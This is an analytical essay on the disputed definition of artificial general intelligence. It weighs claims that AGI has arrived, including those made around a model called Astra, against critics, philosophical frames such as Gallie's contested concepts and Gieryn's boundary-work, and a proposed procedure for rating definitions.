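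The ARC-AGI-1 puzzles were a good test at the time of Agüera y Arcas and Norvig's claim about competence. They meet all the conditions the two writers set, because people can solve them, the grids can be written as text, and each answer is right or wrong. The solver also has to learn each rule from a few examples, which is the ability the two valued most. Yet GPT-4o, released in 2024, solved only 5% of the puzzles. Agüera y Arcas and Norvig wrote that fixing every flaw in the models would mean building a superintelligence, but most people find these puzzles manageable.

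Agüera y Arcas also argues that language is an "AGI-complete" task, meaning that a system that masters it gains a much broader capacity. Predicting the next word of a text requires knowledge of the world as well as grammar. Musser notes that some people who lose their language through brain damage can still do mathematics or play chess. Agüera y Arcas replies that language and reasoning are not so cleanly separated in language models.

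GPT-4o is also a problem for this argument, because it wrote fluently but failed the puzzles. One could answer that it had not fully mastered language, but if mastery includes solving every problem that words can describe, the claim that language brings general ability is true by definition, and no model's failure could count against it.

The essay compares the models with ENIAC, the 1945 machine now recognised as the first general-purpose electronic computer, although it was slow and unreliable. The comparison explains how something can be general and still perform poorly. But engineers know that ENIAC was general because it could repeat instructions and choose between them according to a condition, and anyone can check whether a computer can do both. Nobody has found a similar short list of features that would make a mind general.

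Agüera y Arcas and Norvig attributed other people's reluctance to acknowledge AGI to scepticism about tests, commitment to rival theories, belief in human uniqueness and worry about the economic consequences. They also distinguished two kinds of criticism. An empirical critic predicts that a certain design will fail at something, which a test can disprove. A prescriptive critic would deny that the machine is AGI even if it passed the test, because of how it works. The essay rejects prescriptive criticism, so its definition conflicts with Pei Wang's and any other that would exclude a lookup table.

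### Judging machines as we judge people

Eddy Keming Chen, Mikhail Belkin, Leon Bergen and David Danks wrote the comment in Nature. Their fields include philosophy, computer science and linguistics. Daily Nous' *Is Artificial General Intelligence Here?* (2026) quotes their conclusion that "by reasonable standards" some artificial systems are now generally intelligent.

Chen and his co-authors define general intelligence as "sufficient breadth and depth of cognitive abilities" (quoted in Salvaggio, *The Illusion of AGI, or What Language Models Can Do Without Thought*, 2026). Breadth means ability in several fields, such as mathematics, language, science, practical reasoning and creative work. Depth means doing well in them, not just producing something that looks right. How much is sufficient depends on clear examples of general intelligence, presumably ordinary people, since nobody disputes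 that they have it.

They then argue from fairness. Nobody can observe another person's intelligence or inner experience, so we credit people with general intelligence because of what they say and do, and we don't require them to be perfect or to surpass everyone else. Chen and his co-authors think a machine with similar breadth and depth deserves the same judgement.

This is a good argument against definitions that require a machine to match the best expert in every field, since no person could meet them. It is a weaker argument that current models qualify, because "the same standard" can mean either the same tests or equally good evidence of breadth. When a new colleague explains a complicated contract clearly, we assume that she can also learn the office filing system and notice when a client is confused, because people who can do the first can nearly always do the others. Giving a model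 the same credit would be fair only if these abilities also went together in models, and they often have not. A fair standard would require equally good evidence of breadth, which may mean testing a machine on far more tasks than a person.

The philosophy blog post *Turing cycles* (2026) objects that the comment slips from "general intelligence" to "AGI" and concludes that the question itself is the bigger problem. The slip matters because many readers take AGI to mean a machine that can replace people in most jobs. A system could have the breadth and depth that Chen and his co-authors describe without being reliable enough for that.

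### Flexibility, mechanism and circular tests

Quattrociocchi, Capraro and Marcus replied in Nature and published a longer version online, *Rumors of AGI's arrival have been greatly exaggerated* (2026). In the longer version, they argue that Chen and his co-authors redefined AGI. They say the term originally meant robust, flexible competence in a wide range of environments, including new ones, and kept that meaning for many years. They cite Legg and Hutter's definition of intelligence and later work by Goertzel.

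Gubrud's 1997 definition of AGI was already about work, so economic definitions are not a recent dilution of the term. Legg and Hutter were defining intelligence in general, not AGI. "Sufficient breadth and depth" is also not obviously different from flexible competence across many environments, and people could accept either phrase and still disagree about whether the models qualify as AGI.

Quattrociocchi and colleagues make a stronger argument when they say that benchmark scores do not show flexibility. According to them, Chen and his co-authors treat success in the Turing test as evidence of AGI. But GPT-4o's poor result in the 2025 test had already shown that the test measures something other than general ability. Developers also train models on material that resembles the benchmarks. Quattrociocchi and colleagues cite medical studies from 2025 in which models became unstable after small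 changes to the material, yet kept giving correct answers after researchers had removed key information from the questions, which raises doubts about how they reached those answers.

Their economic evidence is weaker. They cite research from 2023 for the claim that AI can reliably do only a small fraction of the tasks in a typical job, but models have improved greatly since then, as OpenAI's GDPval results suggest. They also cite the economist Daron Acemoglu's estimate that AI will raise productivity by no more than 0.66% over ten years. But that forecast could be right even if AI is perfectly capable, because firms can be slow to use it.

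Their last argument is about how the answers are produced. In 1964 the psychologists Richard Herrnstein and Donald Loveland trained pigeons to distinguish photographs with people in them from photographs without. The birds could then sort photographs they had never seen, but few would conclude that they could reason about people. In a newer experiment, language models and human evaluators rated the reliability of news sources and often reached the same verdict. But when the evidence was thin or conflicting, the humans tended to lower their confidence or withhold judgement, while the models still gave confident ratings.

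This is a failing in anyone whose job is to judge evidence, but it is also a difference in behaviour, so a test that scored confidence as well as verdicts would have detected it. The experiment therefore shows that some tests are too crude, but not that behaviour can never settle the matter. If a model matched people on every such test and critics still cited its mechanism to deny that it was intelligent, their criticism would be prescriptive in Agüera y Arcas and Norvig's sense, and no test result could change it.

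Eryk Salvaggio argues instead that engineers optimise language models to produce text that looks like the work of a thinking person, and that Chen and his co-authors then treat such text as evidence of intelligence. He considers it circular to use the same tests to build a system and to evaluate it.

Salvaggio is right about tests that depend on an observer's impression. A developer can train a model to sound thoughtful, and readers will find it thoughtful whether or not it has thought about anything. His examples include consoling a lonely person, where the user may feel comforted while becoming more isolated. The charge fails where something other than the reader's impression determines success. IBM designed Deep Blue to win at chess, and it did. Salvaggio accepts much the same for programming, since code either runs or doesn't. A fair evaluation of a language model would therefore rely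 mainly on results that don't depend on a reader's impression.

### The "AGI era" and "AGI has arrived"

In the Astra briefing, Brockman at first said cautiously that it was "not unreasonable to feel that we are now in the AGI era", according to Information Age, the magazine of the Australian Computer Society. He added that in a few years people might look back and date the creation of AGI to about this time, and perhaps to this model. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI rolls out GPT-6 Astra, and Greg Brockman says AGI has arrived*, quotes him more plainly as saying "I think we're there", although he left readers to decide for themselves. He closed with "Welcome to the AGI era", as Fried (2026) reported in *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts*.

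His reasons were that models could now solve mathematical problems that had been open for a century, speed up the economy and help people in daily life, according to InfoCom's *Η OpenAI παρουσιάζει το Astra ως αφετηρία της εποχής AGI* (2026). He also stressed that Astra can operate a computer, often faster than any person. OpenAI said a job search that would take a person five hours took Astra 2 minutes and 51 seconds.

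None of this shows that Astra meets the charter's definition, because success at a few impressive tasks doesn't establish what it can do across most jobs. OpenAI's other definition, systems "generally smarter than humans", leaves unclear which humans and at what. But Brockman may not have had either definition in mind. When reporters asked whether OpenAI was formally declaring AGI, he said the term no longer triggered anything in a contract and called it a "mission concept or spiritual concept". *OpenAI's AGI Eras Tour* (Siegler, 2026) interprets this as an admission that AGI had become a marketing term.

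In a podcast recorded before Brockman's remarks, Altman called AGI a very poorly defined, "irrelevant marketing term". He also said that AGI was "sort of" here, or close, and that declaring its arrival would have no significance.

Three days after the launch, Jensen Huang, head of the chipmaker Nvidia, wrote on X that "AGI has arrived." In the post, quoted in The Tribune's *Nvidia Chief Jensen Huang declares arrival of AGI* (2026), he congratulated OpenAI and mentioned the more than 100,000 Nvidia chips used to train Astra, with another 400,000 to come. The number of chips indicates how much computing went into the model, but not what the model can do.

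Huang had declared AGI before. In March the podcaster Lex Fridman asked him when an AI would be able to start a technology company and build it up to a value of $1 billion. "I think it's now," Huang replied, adding that Fridman had not said the company must stay that valuable (Fortune, 2026). He did not mention this criterion in September. *AGI is here, Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang has declared* (Roytburg, 2026) quotes the analyst Gil Luria, who called such a company hypothetical until someone builds one with an AI model or an AI agent builds one alone. *Jensen Huang declares AGI has arrived, again, and again he's selling GPUs* (TechSpot, 2026) reports that Huang had called the AGI milestone senseless during an earnings call less than two weeks before his post.

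Marcus answered within hours that Huang had given "no evidence and no definitions", and accused him of trying to settle a scientific question "by corporate fiat". He also asked whether Huang had a financial incentive, which he clearly does, since Nvidia sells AI chips. But a motive is only a reason to check a claim carefully. The missing definition is a more serious fault, because the claim can't be checked without one.

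The economist Basil Halperin suggested looking at real interest rates, which are adjusted for inflation. He told Roytburg that if investors expected AI to raise economic growth by one percentage point, real rates should rise by about one point. Expected growth of 10% a year would then mean real rates near 10%, but Astra's release hardly moved them. This suggests that investors do not expect an imminent economic transformation. It has little bearing on whether Astra is AGI by the 2023 essay's definition, which does not depend on economic effects.

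### ARC Prize and the AGI Society

ARC Prize could have gained attention by announcing that a machine had reached AGI on its benchmark, ARC-AGI-3. It declined because it defines AGI as the ability to acquire any skill a human can, as efficiently as a human can, and the benchmark covers only the skill of learning small games.

The AGI Society, which is behind the annual conferences that grew out of Goertzel's workshop, published a broader assessment on 10 September. AGI Society's *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI by NVIDIA CEO Jensen Huang* (2026) begins by noting that neither Brockman nor Huang had specified a definition, a test or a standard of evidence. It therefore compares Astra with tests that researchers have proposed over the years, together with results from current benchmarks:

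| Test | What it measures | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Imitation game | Passing for a person in conversation | Evidence from earlier GPT models |
| Lovelace Test | Creating something its designers can't explain by its design | Evidence from earlier GPT models |
| ARC-AGI-3 | Learning unfamiliar games | 62.7% or 99.9%, depending on the harness |
| FrontierMath Tier 4 | Extremely hard mathematics | 97.6% |
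| OSWorld 2.0 | Using a computer | 72.6% |
| Terminal-Bench 4.0 | Working through typed commands | 57.9% |
| Humanity's Last Exam, with tools | Expert academic questions | 57.2% |

OpenAI also reports 59.3% for Astra on Agents' Last Exam and 41.4% on AutomationBench, two tests of whether a model can carry out tasks by itself.

For two of the oldest proposals, then, the evidence is not about Astra. GPT-4.5 passed the Turing test only with an elaborate prompt, and Astra's result would presumably also depend on its instructions, so the earlier result may not carry over. The percentages are about Astra, but they have no pass mark for AGI. One reader could take 57.2% on expert questions as proof that Astra is not AGI, and another could point out that hardly any human would score as well across so many subjects. AGI Society concludes that there is "no generally accepted empirical test" and that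 nobody has evaluated Astra on some of the proposed abilities.

It also warns against treating the abilities of different systems as if they belonged to one. Within days of the two declarations, OpenAI disclosed a proposed solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, an open question about the equations of fluid flow. The proof has yet to be independently checked. A more capable internal model had produced it, and Astra had only helped to formalise and verify it, so citing the proof as evidence that Astra is AGI credits Astra with the other model's work.

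The consultancy Forrester declared that AGI had arrived, using criteria it had already published in August 2025. Forrester's *AGI Has Arrived, But It's Just Barely Competent* (2026) defines AGI as software that autonomously pursues goals across domains by learning new skills, collaborating and building tools. But Forrester's first stage of AGI, which it says Astra has reached, requires only that a system work within a specific domain under close supervision. A system could do that without being autonomous or working across domains, so Astra could reach the first stage without meeting Forrester's own definition of AGI.

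Forrester also thinks Astra narrowly passes on only two of the three abilities. As evidence of tool-building, Forrester cites the software Astra wrote for itself while playing the ARC-AGI-3 games. Astra did this in PRO-LONG, the separate harness that let it run programs, not in the test where it scored 62.7%.

### What the critics of Astra disagree with

Goertzel told Musser that Astra does nothing he could not do himself, though it works faster, and that it lacks a creative spark. The first remark is an odd objection to a claim of human-level ability, because a machine that could do everything Goertzel can do would be at least as able as one very accomplished person. It would fall short only of a superhuman standard. The objection about creativity is better, and someone could test it by giving Astra and a group of researchers the same open problem and asking experts to judge the ideas without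 knowing who produced them.

Joscha Bach, another early AGI researcher, objects that a truly intelligent system would not need to train on the whole internet or use so much computing power for a simple query. It would have read far less than people have, yet learn and reason better. Nobody disputes that language models train on enormous amounts of text, so Bach and Agüera y Arcas could agree on every fact about Astra and still disagree about whether it is AGI. Like Chollet, Bach counts efficient learning as part of intelligence, while Agüera y Arcas looks at the range of things a system can do once it has learned.

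Toby Walsh of the University of New South Wales made a testable prediction, telling Information Age that he would eat his hat if nobody found trivial things that an eight-year-old can do and Astra can't. Rebecca Johnson of the University of Sydney doubts that tests can currently settle whether Astra is AGI, because the term has no stable definition.

Marcus points to ten tasks that he and Miles Brundage, a former OpenAI researcher, had proposed. A machine would have to complete at least eight of them. Roytburg presents them as things a well-educated adult can do, but one is to write a screenplay good enough for an Oscar. Forrester complains that several of the tasks require something closer to superintelligence, and that Marcus had earlier helped develop the ten-domain definition. The two sides disagree here mainly about which humans a machine has to match.

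One way to sort these disputes is to ask whether both sides would still disagree if they had a complete and accurate list of what the system can and can't do. If so, the dispute is about the word "AGI"; otherwise, it is about the system. The last column of the table applies this test to the main claims.

| Claim | Definition used | Evidence offered | Strongest objection | Dispute is about |
|---|---|---|---|---|
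| Language models were AGI by 2023 | Competence at nearly any information task, including unforeseen ones | Range of topics and tasks, and learning from instructions | Models of the time failed simple puzzles that met the definition's conditions | The system, for competence; the word, for how much competence is enough |
| AI systems were generally intelligent by February 2026 | Breadth and depth sufficient by the standard we apply to people | Performance in many fields and in the Turing test | Success at one task predicts less about other tasks in models than in people | Mostly the system |
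| Astra began the "AGI era" (Brockman) | None stated | Open mathematical problems solved, and skill at using a computer | Without a criterion, nobody can say whether the evidence is enough | The word |
| "AGI has arrived" (Huang) | None stated in September; a $1 billion company in March | The number of chips and the speed of progress | The evidence does not concern what Astra can do | The word in September; the system under the March definition |
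| Astra is "competent" AGI (Forrester) | Autonomous work across domains, with learning, collaboration and tool-building | Astra's play in the ARC-AGI-3 games | The first stage requires neither autonomy nor work across domains | Mostly the word |

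## The argument that AGI is a political boundary

Some disputes about AGI would continue even if both sides had a complete list of what a system can do. Several critics think this is because the line between AGI and other machines is political. Some mean that every definition of AGI depends on values, while others mean that companies choose whichever definition is profitable for them. These are separate claims, since a definition can depend on values without anyone profiting from it.

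### Four steps

The argument runs as follows:

1. People can defend many different thresholds for AGI, and a machine may pass one and fail another.
2. No fact about machines shows which threshold is right.
3. The choice affects investment, jobs, regulation and the standing of human beings.
4. Interests therefore settle where the line goes, and measurement does not.

This argument is a reconstruction that combines steps from different writers. *Unsocial Intelligence* (Blili-Hamelin, Hancox-Li and Smart, 2024) makes the most detailed case for the first step. For the second, Musser quotes Goertzel, who calls the human level "an arbitrary point" because he sees no reason to expect people to be the pinnacle of intelligence.

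Several critics of the AI industry accept the third step. In *The Danger Of Superhuman AI Is Not What You Think*, the philosopher Shannon Vallor adds the point about human standing, arguing that talk of "superhuman" AI erases what matters most about being human. The fourth step is closest to the claim in *The Myth of AGI* (Hanna and Bender, 2025) that definitions of AGI vary mainly to suit the finances of the people trying to build it or the mystique of fringe ideologies.

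*Definitional alignment before capability alignment*, a June 2026 preprint by J. E. Aguilera Briones, comes closest to making the whole argument. It holds that whoever defines AGI also determines when people can say it has arrived, and that this timing affects company valuations and can trigger or delay regulation. But Aguilera Briones does not take the argument's last step, because he refuses to infer people's motives from their interests.

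Musser writes that the field used to redraw the boundary after each advance to keep humans and machines apart, whereas the leading AI companies now try to remove it. This history would fit the idea that people move the boundary when it suits them, but it isn't enough to show that they do, because some of the earlier changes, such as dropping chess as a sign of general intelligence, corrected a mistake about what the task requires.

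### A concept that describes and evaluates

Blili-Hamelin and colleagues argue that intelligence, like health and well-being, is what philosophers call a "thick" concept, one that both describes and evaluates. Calling a firefighter brave, for example, reports that she went into danger and praises her for it. They argue that intelligence is thick because calling behaviour intelligent partly means approving of it. They think AGI inherits this feature and adds another value judgement, about what technology is worth building.

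They then identify the choices behind existing definitions. One choice is whether to count only economic value. Mustafa Suleyman and Michael Bhaskar proposed a test in which a machine has several months to turn $100,000 into $1 million. The AI researcher Nils Nilsson preferred to measure the share of ordinary human jobs that machines can do acceptably. Another choice is whether a machine needs a body. Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak suggested testing whether it can walk into an unfamiliar American home and make coffee.

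A less obvious choice is whether to judge a machine's goals as well as its ability to achieve them. Legg and Hutter measure how well an agent achieves its goals, whatever they are, so a machine that is very good at covering the world in paperclips could count as highly intelligent. Blili-Hamelin and colleagues point out that intelligence could also include working out which goals are worth pursuing. A machine that meets this standard might refuse a foolish order, and whether people want such a machine is a question of values.

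Definitions also differ over whose intelligence to compare the machine with. Most tests compare it with individuals, but the philosopher Nick Bostrom has also considered the combined intellectual ability of all humanity. A machine that is far better at chemistry than any one chemist could still be far less capable than all chemists together.

These examples support the first step of the argument well, but they are less convincing as evidence that every choice of this kind is a judgement about worth. Blili-Hamelin and colleagues say that leaving physical tasks out of a definition privileges the mental over the physical, but a railway map leaves out rivers without implying that rivers matter less. They make a better point about the effects of using the definition as a research goal. If laboratories get money and attention for passing mental tests, fewer people may work on robots that can help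 someone out of bed.

One reply is that a definition only provides a shared vocabulary. *Levels of AGI* starts by offering a common language for comparing models, assessing risks and measuring progress. Blili-Hamelin and colleagues answer that one language may not serve all three purposes. For example, someone measuring progress would want a scale with many small steps, while someone worried about biological weapons might care about a single ability. They also note that *Levels of AGI* rejects the $1 million test partly because it could encourage machines to pursue goals in harmful ways, which is a good reason but goes beyond vocabulary.

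They propose giving the people whom AI will affect a say in defining its future forms. They suggest doing this through elected representatives or citizens' assemblies, in which a selected group of ordinary people debates an issue, rather than holding a referendum on every question. They also think experts need to do more than publish their assumptions. They cite work on the UN's climate panel, where developed countries supplied 89% of government reviews of the summary for policymakers. A country without specialists in carbon accounting may be unable to work out the alternatives even when the assumptions are published.

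An assembly could sensibly decide which abilities should bring a machine under stricter rules. But even if that threshold should be a political choice, someone would still have to test whether a particular machine meets it.

### Six traps for researchers

All three writers also contributed to *Stop treating 'AGI' as the north-star goal of AI research*, a 16-author paper that appeared at a leading machine-learning conference in 2025. It describes six traps in how researchers choose their goals and argues that talk of AGI makes them worse.

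The first trap is the "illusion of consensus", in which people who use the same word assume they want the same thing, so they never discuss their disagreement. A related trap is to presume that a goal is neutral when it contains ethical or political choices. The paper gives universal intelligence as an example, since Legg and Hutter's formula looks purely technical.

The example shows that a choice can be arbitrary without being political in any ordinary sense. The formula needs a reference machine, and changing the machine can reverse the ranking of two agents. But nobody's job or investment is known to depend on which machine a theorist picks. So the second step of the argument can be true of a definition even when the third is false.

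"Supercharging bad science" is the trap of making claims too vague to refute. If a team says its model is a step towards AGI, it can cite almost any good result as support afterwards. "Generality debt" means relying on a tool's supposed flexibility to put off deciding what it is for. A hospital that buys a general assistant may never write down what the assistant must do, and then cannot check whether it works. The paper lists eight meanings of generality in machine learning, including variety of tasks, variety of data and success on problems unlike those in training.

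In a "goal lottery", luck or incentives make a goal popular although nobody has shown that it is worthwhile. The paper's examples include OpenAI's economic definition of AGI and the pursuit of top benchmark scores. It also questions whether the ARC puzzles do more good than harm, because the publicity around them encourages that pursuit. The last trap is "normalized exclusion", which leaves affected communities and whole academic disciplines out of the discussion.

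The authors recommend that researchers state specific goals, pursue many of them, and involve more kinds of people in choosing them. They admit they can't rule out that a better definition of AGI would avoid the traps. But they think people want AGI as a goal largely because it promises a single vision for the field, which conflicts with having many goals. They add that the word now has too much cultural weight for careful researchers to control.

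The first of these answers is an objection to having one overriding goal, and it would apply even if everyone agreed what AGI meant. The paper's evidence that the term itself makes the traps worse is also weak. Its examples of goal lotteries include the bubble in expert systems (programs built from hand-written rules) and the decades in which researchers neglected neural networks. Both happened before the term AGI was in general use, so researchers can evidently fall into these traps without it.

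### Who gains from the word

Hanna and Bender call AGI a vague term for a technology that will somehow bring endless abundance. They argue that the term makes a program good at one task, such as predicting words, seem capable of important social and scientific work. Eric Schmidt, the former head of Google, has said that AGI will solve climate change, a claim that makes the emissions from data centres seem justified. Hanna and Bender also argue that promises of AGI helped motivate Stargate, a huge AI infrastructure project announced with Donald Trump in January 2025, and a ten-year ban on state AI laws that the US House of Representatives passed that year.

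The AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the AI industry, makes a similar case. It says that AGI has become "the argument to end all other arguments", a milestone so abstract and absolute that it takes priority over everything else. If AGI is always about to arrive, investors have a reason to keep paying for larger data centres and governments have an excuse to delay regulating the systems already in use.

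In *Deep Hype in Artificial General Intelligence*, Belsunces Gonçalves (2025) tries to explain why a vague promise can last so long. A promise to transform civilisation at some unstated time can survive many disappointments because its supporters can always change what they expect and when. A narrowly defined product such as insulin either works or fails, and failure is hard to recover from. A vague promise can also attract investors who would disagree if they had to write down what they were buying.

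This account is plausible, but it is theoretical and based on public statements, and it does not compare money raised on vague promises with money raised on specific ones. Some other evidence suggests that the term AGI matters less than its critics think. One of Hanna and Bender's own examples, the claim by California's governor that technology could help with traffic and homelessness, was about "AI", not AGI. The AI Now Institute describes a US programme of the 1980s that spent $1 billion of public money on general advances in AI and failed, before AGI was a popular term. And in July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove the ban on state AI laws, so any influence that promises of AGI had in the House was not enough to get the ban enacted.

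The AI Now Institute also cites a survey in which 76% of nearly 500 AI researchers thought that scaling up current methods was unlikely or very unlikely to produce AGI. It uses the survey as evidence against the companies' predictions, but both depend on what AGI means. If the term has no clear meaning, the researchers may have been answering different questions.

Companies clearly gain from the term AGI, but the fourth step of the argument also requires that those gains determine where people draw the line. One way to test this is to compare people with the same employer. In 2023, Agüera y Arcas of Google declared that AGI was already here, while *Levels of AGI*, from Google DeepMind, gave the best systems only its lowest general grade. If Google's commercial interest had determined the line, the two assessments should have agreed.

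A defender of the fourth step could answer that people also have reputations and theories to protect. They do, but if any interest counts, the claim can explain whatever verdict someone reaches and so can't predict it. Aguilera Briones notes that an economic definition can help one company delay regulation by saying AGI is far off, and another raise money by saying it is close. The same company can do both with different audiences, so knowing its interests would not tell us which verdict to expect.

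### General intelligence and phlogiston

Vallor's objection is more radical. In an October 2025 post, reproduced in 4gravitons' *AGI Is an Economic Term, Not a Computer Science Term* (2025), she says that general intelligence "does not refer to anything real" and compares it to phlogiston, a substance that many eighteenth-century chemists believed burning things released. But metals gain weight when they burn, which is hard to explain if they are losing something. Antoine Lavoisier explained this better by showing that they combine with oxygen, and chemists gave up the idea of phlogiston.

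In the abstract of a 2026 talk at the Santa Fe Institute, Vallor urges scientists to help remove the idea of general intelligence from research and policy in the same way. She would ask which abilities, human or not, people and the planet need and still lack, rather than when AGI will arrive.

The comparison with phlogiston works best when general intelligence is meant as the cause of the correlations between mental tests. If the mutualism model is right, those correlations have no common cause, just as there was no phlogiston behind fire. But psychologists have not yet agreed on that model, so it has not replaced general intelligence the way oxygen replaced phlogiston.

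The comparison also doesn't fit people who, like Gubrud, use the term AGI but don't use it to explain anything. A chemist who says that phlogiston makes wood burn is wrong if phlogiston doesn't exist, but someone who predicts a machine that can do nearly any job can be right without any hidden substance existing. The title of the 4gravitons post suggests this alternative by treating AGI as a term from economics.

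Vallor's view also fits awkwardly with the four steps. If general intelligence refers to nothing, there is nothing for a line to divide, so the problem cannot be that interests have put the line in the wrong place. Someone who thinks a democratic assembly should choose the threshold has to disagree with her that the term refers to nothing.

### Gallie's contested concepts

In *Essentially Contested Concepts* (1956), the philosopher W. B. Gallie offered an explanation for disputes that never end even though nobody is confused. He imagined a sport in which the champions are whichever team plays best, with no score and no official judge. Supporters of powerful play and supporters of skilful play could argue forever about which team was champion, and both would have good reasons. Gallie thought concepts such as art and democracy worked this way.

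Under his conditions, the concept must name an achievement that people value. It must have several parts, which people can weigh differently, and its use must be open to change as circumstances change. Each side must know that others dispute how it uses the concept. All sides must also accept the authority of an original example, and their rivalry should help to preserve or develop what was good in it.

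Aguilera Briones finds that intelligence meets several of these conditions. It is a term of approval, it is complex and open to revision, and its users know that others disagree. He leaves open whether the two sides share an original example, and concludes only that more evidence about machines may not end the dispute.

The human mind is the obvious candidate for AGI's original example. Chen and his co-authors rely on it when they ask that we judge machines as we judge people. But Goldfeder and colleagues deny that humans are general, and Legg and Hutter wanted a measure in which people have no special place. It is also unclear whether arguing about AGI improves anyone's understanding of the human mind, as Gallie's last condition would require.

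Suppose everyone agreed to replace "AGI" with two new words, one for a machine that can do most jobs and another for a machine that can learn almost any skill a person can. Gubrud and Voss could probably each take one and lose nothing. Rival democrats would be much less willing to give up the word "democracy", because each side thinks the other's system does not deserve the name. Some people would want to keep "AGI" too, but often because it attracts money or attention. Gallie's idea therefore fits "intelligence" better than "AGI".

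Even a good fit would not justify abandoning the term. *Stop treating 'AGI' as the north-star goal of AI research* cites a 2016 argument by Deirdre Mulligan and others that disagreement about privacy is useful because it lets the concept adapt to new technology. Lawyers and engineers protect privacy even though they disagree about what it is.

### Gieryn's boundary-work

The sociologist Thomas Gieryn introduced the term "boundary-work" in 1983 for how scientists describe science to distinguish it from other activities. One of his examples is the Victorian physicist John Tyndall, who stressed that science was useful when comparing it with religion, but that scientists sought knowledge for its own sake when comparing it with the work of engineers and mechanics. Both descriptions helped scientists win support, though they were in tension with each other.

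The early history of AGI contains boundary-work in almost exactly this sense. Bryson objected that the name divided researchers into those with a worthy goal and those without one. Critics of AGI do boundary-work too, not just its promoters. Marcus was defending a boundary when he challenged Huang's declaration, and so is Vallor when she asks scientists to exclude general intelligence from legitimate science.

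Musser's boundary is between humans and machines, whereas Gieryn was interested in who counts as a scientist and who can speak with a scientist's authority. Gieryn's idea explains much about arguments over who may declare that AGI has been achieved, but less about whether a machine resembles a person.

The fact that a boundary serves the people who drew it doesn't by itself show that the boundary is mistaken. Gieryn described how anatomists in nineteenth-century Edinburgh shut out the phrenologists, who claimed to read people's characters from the shape of their skulls. The anatomists had positions and reputations to protect, but they were also right, because bumps on the skull do not reveal character.

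### Planets and blood pressure

Many of the lines scientists use are partly conventions, such as the threshold for a fever. In 2006 the International Astronomical Union voted that a planet must orbit the Sun, be massive enough for its gravity to make it nearly round, and have cleared the neighbourhood of its orbit. Pluto fails the last condition, so it stopped being classified as a planet even though Pluto itself had not changed.

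Some astronomers still object, but they can work with those who don't, because both sides agree on Pluto's size and orbit and know what the vote was about. By one calculation, each of the eight planets has thousands of times the mass of everything else in its orbital zone, while Pluto has less than a tenth of the mass of everything else in its zone. That gap gives the convention a physical basis, though astronomers didn't have to define planets by it.

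High blood pressure is a closer parallel because much more depends on its definition. In 2017 the main American heart associations lowered the threshold from 140/90 to 130/80, so a man with a reading of 135/85 now counted as having high blood pressure. The share of US adults classified as having the condition rose from about 32% to about 46%. European guidelines kept the old threshold.

The first three steps of the political argument apply here. People can defend either threshold. The body has no natural cutoff, because the risk of dying from a stroke or heart disease rises steadily with blood pressure. In middle age, it roughly doubles with each 20-point increase in the upper reading from about 115. The choice also affects patients, insurers and companies that sell drugs. But these steps don't show that interests settle the matter. In a large trial before the change, high-risk patients had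 about a quarter fewer major heart problems and strokes when doctors aimed for an upper reading below 120 instead of below 140. Doctors still had to make a value judgement in weighing this benefit against side effects and cost, but the trial's results limited what they could reasonably conclude.

The fourth step therefore also needs the premise that no agreed measurement underlies the boundary and limits the influence of interests on it. For AGI this premise is partly true. *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence* points out that forecasts of an "intelligence explosion" depend on assuming that intelligences can be ranked in a single order. If they can't, a graph of the explosion has no quantity on its vertical axis that could grow exponentially.

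Two systems can sometimes be ranked without deciding how much each ability counts. GPT-5 did at least as well as GPT-4 in all ten domains that Hendrycks and colleagues scored, and better in seven. Anyone who accepts those ten tests has to rank GPT-5 higher, whatever weight they give each one. The weights matter when each side is ahead in some domains. If an educated adult is worse at mathematics than GPT-5 but, unlike GPT-5, remembers yesterday, which of the two is more intelligent depends on how much mathematics and memory count.

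Comparisons between successive models can be fairly objective, but comparisons with people, which AGI usually involves, are not. There is also no organization like the astronomers' union whose vote on the definition of AGI would be accepted by most people who use the term.

### A destination that is vague close up

Geoffrey Irving, an AI safety researcher, has responded to complaints about the term by arguing that a destination can be vague close up and still be a real direction of travel. *Disagreement on AGI suggests it's near*, a LessWrong post, makes a similar argument using a holiday in New York. Everyone agrees on the general direction from far away, but as the travellers get closer they have to choose between the state and the city, then between Brooklyn and Broadway, and finally between seats in a theatre. The post concludes that people argue so much about whether AGI has arrived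 because it is very near.

The comparison illustrates how a term can be meaningful without a sharp boundary. "New York" has no precise meaning in the sentence "Let's go to New York", but a traveller who flies from Chicago to Los Angeles is farther from it than before. Similarly, GPT-5 was closer to AGI than GPT-4 by most definitions in use.

Disagreement is weaker evidence that the destination is near. Gubrud and Voss already meant different things by AGI when no machine came close to meeting either definition. Twenty years ago, existing systems failed to qualify under nearly all definitions, whereas now they qualify under some and not others. That suggests machines have entered the disputed region, but the region may be large, just as a traveller who has reached Buffalo is in New York State but still more than 350 miles by road from Manhattan.

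The definitions may also differ on what counts as progress. A company that trains its next model on twice as much text may move closer to AGI as Agüera y Arcas understands it, but no closer to the efficient learner that Bach has in mind. Irving's reply holds where the definitions agree, which has to be checked for each kind of progress.

A loose definition of AGI is also of little use to anyone who has to act at the point when it is reached. People can work towards AGI with only a rough idea of what it is, but a contract that ends a payment when AGI is achieved has to specify what counts as achieving it.

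### A procedure for judging claims

*Definitional alignment before capability alignment* proposes rules for such cases. It does not offer a new definition of AGI. Instead, it rates existing ones by how well independent judges could use them to reach a verdict. Aguilera Briones groups the definitions by what they count as success and gives each group's main example a rating of low, partial or high on five criteria:

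| What counts as success | Can be tested | Requires breadth | Clear about autonomy | States the comparison | Stable over time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Beating people at chosen tasks | Partial | Low | Low | Low | Low |
| Doing most valuable work (OpenAI's charter) | Partial | Partial | Partial | Partial | Partial |
| A place on a scale of levels (*Levels of AGI*) | Partial | High | High | Partial | Partial |
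| Matching an educated adult in ten domains | High | High | Partial | High | Partial |
| Learning new skills efficiently (ARC-AGI) | High | High | Partial | High | Partial |

He gives no total score because a single number would hide the differences. A separate, unscored audit records who wrote the definition, who gains from the verdict, who certifies it, whether outsiders can check or challenge it, and who may change the rules. A company's interest in a verdict affects whether its definition is fit to serve as a public standard, but does not make the definition false.

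Aguilera Briones applies the procedure to the claim that current systems are AGI because they outperform a well-educated adult on many cognitive tasks. The claim can hold if outperforming people on chosen tasks is enough. It fails under the ten-domain definition, which also compares machines with a well-educated adult but requires a match in every domain. The claim uses the same demanding phrase with an easier test. *Levels of AGI* gave the systems its lowest general grade, and the ARC results also counted against the claim. The economic definition could not settle it without evidence about how much work machines had taken over.

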